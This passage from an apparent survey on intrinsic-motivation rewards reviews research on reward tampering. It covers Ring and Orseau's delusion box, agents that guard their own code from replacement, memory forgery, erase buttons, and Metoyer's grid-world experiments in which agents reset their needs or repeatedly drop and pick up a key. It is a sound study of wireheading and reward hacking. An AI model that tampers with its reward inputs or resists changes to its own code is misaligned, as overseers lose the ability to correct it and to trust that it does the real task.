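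Rewarding improbable text without limit would encourage nonsense, so *CDE* adds the bonus to an ordinary reward r and caps the bonus at |r|/κ, where κ is a constant. If κ is 2, a correct answer that earns 1 can get a bonus of at most 0.5, and a wrong answer that earns 0 gets no bonus, however improbable its text is.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) calculates a bonus for diversity from the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes while processing text. This bonus is closer to count-based novelty than to surprise. The paper avoids prediction-error curiosity and random network distillation because both need extra networks, which complicates training large models.

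In *CDE*, the surprise comes from sentences the model wrote itself, whereas for Pathak and colleagues' agent it came from the environment. The bonus is therefore about the model's own state, as a confidence reward is, and only the ordinary reward depends on whether the answer is right.

He and colleagues describe a method whose reward does depend on an observation. The model reads ordinary text and writes out some reasoning before predicting the next token. Its reward is how much the reasoning improved its prediction of the token that came next. As with the other rewards, nobody has to supply a correct answer, but here the text can show that the model was wrong.

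## What agents do when they can change their own inputs or memory

A language model rewarded for its own confidence can get more reward just by becoming more confident. If a reward is about the world, changing itself in this way shouldn't increase the reward, because the world stays the same. In the 2011 paper that defined the knowledge-seeking agent's simple utility function, Ring and Orseau examined whether four idealised agents would deceive themselves if they could.

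### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which is everything the agent might want to observe, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts. One affects the inner environment in the usual way, and the other is a program d that the box runs on the next observation:

o = d(oₑ)

Here oₑ is what the inner environment sends and o is what the agent receives. At first, the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that produces any observation the agent chooses. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to think the box probably exists, and P is the probability it assigns to this.

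All four agents are variations on AIXI, and they differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of each observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Using the box is then worth more than P per step. If the agent expects an average reward of r̄ without using the box, not using it is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

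P > 1/(2 − r̄)

With an average reward of 0.5, the agent needs to be 67% sure that the box exists. It can leave the rest of each observation unchanged, so it still sees the world.

Aslanides demonstrated this behaviour in the browser-based maze. One tile let the agent alter its sensors so that every observation carried an enormous reward. The agent looked for the ordinary reward dispenser until the tile came within the six steps it could plan ahead, then went straight to the tile. After that, every action was equally rewarding, and the agent did nothing useful.

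The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations first show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the goal takes ten steps to reach, but a single observation would count as success. Using the box is then worth at least P/2, and actually reaching the goal is worth at most 1/2¹⁰, so the agent will use the box if P is above 1/512.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. It would make many errors before it learned a complicated environment, but it can learn much sooner that it has a box for replacing its observations. It then programs the box to output something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros. The goal-seeking agent also replaces its observations, so neither agent sees the environment any longer.

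The knowledge-seeking agent may experiment with a delusion box, but it won't keep using it, because it gains utility by ruling out hypotheses. Suppose it begins with four, weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and only the last two include a delusion box. Trying the box can rule out the first two and raise the agent's utility from −1 to −1/4. But if the agent keeps replacing its observations with the output of its own program, it will see the same thing whichever of the remaining two is true. It has to look at the inner environment to rule out one of them and reach −1/8.

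Ring and Orseau conclude that only the knowledge-seeking agent is interested in the environment.

### Does only the knowledge-seeker care about the world?

Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and support most of them with "arguments" instead of proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an optimal version that knows the true environment when it chooses actions, although its utility still depends on its original weights. They expect similar behavior from an agent that is still learning, but they don't prove it.

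*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box must not be able to generate random observations. Otherwise, the box could attract Ring and Orseau's agent just as the coin in Room B does.

The claim that the other agents care only about an inner value depends on how Ring and Orseau defined them. Their reward-seeker and goal-seeker get utility from observations, so false observations are enough to give them high utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent should first infer a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be happy, so he has a reason to avoid delusions about how they are. He can still watch a film, because he doesn't use it to update his beliefs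 about the real world.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) distinguish optimising evidence from optimising the state of the environment. A chess program that optimises evidence might alter its sensors to report a win, while one that optimises the state of the board has to win the game. They compare this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers its users pleasant delusions and which only the first program would enter.

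The same change would protect the star critic in Room C. If the agent's reward depends on seeing a star, it can program the box to show one. This doesn't work if the reward depends on the probability its model gives to a star being on the panel, because the agent knows that it produced the star itself and the probability stays at 50%. This agent cares more about the panel than the knowledge-seeker does, since finding a circle there would lower its reward. Ring and Orseau's conclusion may be right about their four agents, but an agent can have an interest in the world without wanting knowledge.

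Hibbard supports his proposal with two examples but gives no general proof that agents built this way avoid delusion. The proposal also requires the designer to describe what the agent should care about before the agent has learned its model, and the description may not match anything in the model.

Ring and Orseau didn't consider empowerment, but the delusion box could inflate it. Suppose the agent's sensor can show 16 pictures. The agent can make any of them appear by choosing the right program, so the channel from its actions to its sensor carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits in every room. Room A, with its blank wall, would then offer more empowerment than Room D did without the box. The calculation is correct because the agent can choose what it sees, but the box gives it no control over anything else. Measuring the agent's influence on the inner environment would avoid the problem, though Klyubin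 and his colleagues deliberately measured influence through the agent's own sensors.

### Agents whose code can change

Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and rewrite that code. This makes the agent mortal, since the environment can replace its code with a program that no longer pursues the agent's goal.

A survival agent, by comparison, has a utility of 1 whenever its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In some environments, this agent will stop exploring. For example, if it comes to believe that a certain action would delete its code for one step, it will never try that action again, so it will never find out if the action is harmless.

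In a special case that Ring and Orseau describe, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the survival agent. The only other program that could replace its code is a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to report zero reward. As long as the reward-seeker keeps its code, the box gives it the maximum reward at every step, so it only has to protect itself, and it pays attention to the world only to look for threats.

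The results for the other agents are less definite. The goal-seeker might look for a safe place to use the box, which could involve hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker has to choose between watching for danger, which leads to prediction errors, and blinding itself, which leaves it unprotected.

The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code to go on learning, which makes it more cautious. But survival alone doesn't achieve its goal. Ring and Orseau argue this using a simpler agent that is rewarded whenever an observation surprises it. Working code is necessary for that agent to be surprised, but not sufficient.

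They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This goes beyond what they have shown, because an agent that never deceives itself could still do a lot of damage in order to learn.

An agent that can change its code might also replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. A knowledge-seeking agent that does both wouldn't rewrite itself to be satisfied with ignorance, because it would then learn less, and by its current utility function it would value that future less.

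### When the environment rewrites an agent's memory

*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, by Orseau and Ring, considers an environment that can alter the agent's record of its past. The agent can check the record by working out what it would have done at each step. If the record contains an action the agent would not have taken, the environment has altered it.

This check misses some forgeries. The environment can let the agent act for a while, cut off the end of the record, and change the last remaining observation. The shortened record passes the check because it contains only actions the agent would have taken. A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that the environment could still deceive the prediction-seeking and reward-seeking agents any number of times. In some environments, these agents' behaviour eventually becomes predictable, so the environment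 can forge a full-length record containing the right actions.

According to one argument, an environment could succeed in only a finite number of forgeries against a knowledge-seeking agent that carries a clock. If a forger could always predict the agent's actions, there would be two environments that differed only in the result of an action the agent never took. The agent would never discover which one it was in, but a knowledge-seeker is supposed to find out eventually. Orseau and Ring point out a gap in this argument, which is that a forger might be able to turn a genuine record into a false one without predicting anything.

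Something other than the agent carries out these forgeries. Whether an agent would choose to lose its own memory depends on how forgetting affects its reward.

### An erase button in the four rooms

Suppose the agent in the four-room example can press an erase button between visits. The button removes the agent's visit counts and everything the agent has learned since reading the guidebook. It doesn't change the agent's habits, so the agent can learn to press the button if pressing it leads to reward.

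An agent rewarded for information gain can earn 1 bit on every visit to Room C, instead of only the first, by erasing its memory each time. It relearns the same true fact on each visit.

The table gives total rewards for 100 visits. In Room D, the agent chooses each door equally often.

| Signal | Room | Never erasing | Erasing before every visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | C | 1 | 100 |
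| Learning progress, losses ignored | C | 1 | 100 |
| Learning progress, losses included | C | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction error | C | 1 | 100 |
| Prediction error | B | 100 | 100 |
| Count bonus | Any | 18.6 | 100 |
| True empowerment | D | 200 | 200 |
| Empowerment estimated by a trained inverse model | D | 200 | 0 |

If learning progress counts losses as well as gains, erasing the symbol raises the agent's average error on the panel from 0 bits to 1, for a reward of −1. Looking again earns 1, so each round of forgetting and relearning totals 0. The same telescoping sum protects the sealed audit. However, the critic needs a record of how good the agent's model was before the agent forgot. If the button also wipes that record, the agent avoids the penalty.

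If erasing is treated as another change of belief, the usual formula for information gain would give the agent an infinite reward for forgetting, because the KL divergence from certainty back to 50:50 is infinite. The entropy version gives −1 bit instead. Ring and Orseau's utility function also discourages forgetting, because losing the record of the panel would lower the agent's utility from −1/2 back to −1.

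A carelessly defined measure of compression progress might also reward an agent for deleting data. For example, an agent that deletes a record of 64 coin flips has 64 fewer bits to store. Schmidhuber's definition rules this out by testing the old and new models on the same history, but that is possible only if the history still exists somewhere.

Prediction error gives the agent a reason to erase its memory only if nothing else can keep surprising it. If the agent can visit the coin in Room B, it can earn 1 bit per visit without forgetting anything. The count bonus makes erasing worthwhile in every room, even in front of the blank wall.

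Erasing the agent's memory does not change its true empowerment, but it resets the inverse model used to estimate it. Because the estimate depends on memory, an agent rewarded for a high estimate has a reason to protect its memory. If a designer rewarded only increases in the estimate, the agent would again gain reward by forgetting where the doors lead and then relearning it.

Agents can be trained to delete items from their own memory. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of language-model agents, describes a system called Memory-R1 that uses reinforcement learning to teach an agent when to do this. Agents can also forget without choosing to. According to *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), learning systems can lose earlier knowledge as they update, even when their task hasn't changed. If a reward counts knowledge gained but not knowledge lost, an agent could therefore earn it by relearning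 what an update had just erased.

One remedy is to keep the record where the agent can't erase it. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent to explore web applications. A step counted as novel if it made the application run code it hadn't run before. They measured this from the application itself and didn't reset the record when the browser returned to the start page. Otherwise, they point out, an agent could collect reward by cycling through a few familiar states.

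When an outside record determines what counts as new, forgetting is a handicap, because the agent no longer knows what it has already tried. Tian and colleagues tested an agent that kept a compressed memory of every step. On ten unfamiliar applications, it ran new code on an average of 20.7 out of 50 steps. Two other agents of similar size, which cut down their histories, averaged 8.4 and 5.9. Tian and colleagues think lost memories explain the difference, but the agents were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

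Moving the record also changes what the reward is about. A count in the agent's memory changes when the agent forgets, but a record of which code has run depends on what has happened to the application.

### Resetting a need

Researchers classified this kind of tampering well before they tested it on homeostatic rewards like hunger. The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, in which rats neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as one kind of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a reward. In 2021, Everitt, Hutter and two colleagues separated tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. Under this division, the delusion box tampers with the input, and an agent that rewrites its utility function tampers with the function. Memory is harder to classify because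 it is an input to a reward for learning and also part of what that reward is about.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested tampering with the input in small grid worlds. In DoorKey, agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, they had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Finishing sooner earned a larger task reward.

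The agents also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need h started at 0.5 and grew slowly up to a maximum of 1, unless the agent did something that relieved it. As with hunger, the reward was the fall in a drive, which here was

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

D started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Because the rewards telescope, an agent can't earn more than 0.75 from its needs in one attempt. Letting the needs grow and relieving them again adds nothing to the total, because the agent loses as much reward while they grow as it gains from the extra relief.

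In some runs, Metoyer gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to 0. With this action, they learned to solve DoorKey in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it, and KeyCorridor in 0 of 20, compared with 20 of 20.

For one rate of growth in DoorKey, Metoyer also tested agents with no needs and agents that had to pay for each reset.

| Reward and reset action | Runs that solved DoorKey, out of 20 |
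|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task and needs, no reset | 20 |
| Task and needs, free reset | 1 |
| Task and needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 |
| Task and needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 |
| Task and needs, reset costs 1 | 20 |

The needs helped the agents learn as long as the agents couldn't reset them. When resetting carried no penalty, the agents did worse than agents without needs. A moderate penalty solved the problem. Metoyer had expected the agents to keep failing at a penalty of 0.1.

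The agents could earn more reward by solving the task than by only resetting their needs. An attempt that doesn't solve the task can earn at most 0.75 in total. In all 200 layouts of each world that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also solving the task. The trained DoorKey agents earned only about 0.7. This doesn't show that they preferred the reset to the task, because their behaviour was still close to random, and at the slower rate of growth they used the reset less often than an agent choosing actions at random would.

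Metoyer proposes that a nearly random agent already presses the reset often enough to keep its needs low, so it gets almost all the available relief, and the rare reward for finishing the task has little influence on what it learns. Metoyer didn't test this explanation. The experiments used two simple worlds and one learning algorithm, and the check on the best possible behaviour came after the results were in. Still, the effect is large enough to be convincing evidence that limiting total reward doesn't by itself keep a learning agent on task.

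Agents could also exploit the needs without a reset. In DoorKey, some learned to repeatedly drop the key and pick it up. This happened in 18 of 20 runs when the needs grew quickly, and in none when they grew slowly. These agents were acting on the world, as intended, but they still weren't doing the task.

Resetting a need differs from erasing a memory because the reset lowers the reading without the event that normally lowers it, as a drug can reduce hunger without food. An agent that erases its memory of the symbol in Room C really does become ignorant of it, and learns when it looks again. The closest equivalent to the reset would be to set the agent's error reading to 0 without changing its model, or to make it certain that the symbol is a star without having looked.

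A need also grows back if the agent does nothing, whereas ignorance returns only if the agent forgets or the world changes. Including losses in the reward limits its total in both cases, to 0.75 in Metoyer's worlds and 1 bit in Room C. This removes the incentive to erase the symbol, but Metoyer's agents failed at their task even though the incentives favoured solving it.

Metoyer's results don't show which kind of variable is easier to exploit. The agent's need for new views depended on a memory of what it had seen in the current attempt. The reset cleared that need and the other two, but not the memory. Metoyer says that a novelty reward whose memory the agent can reset remains untested.
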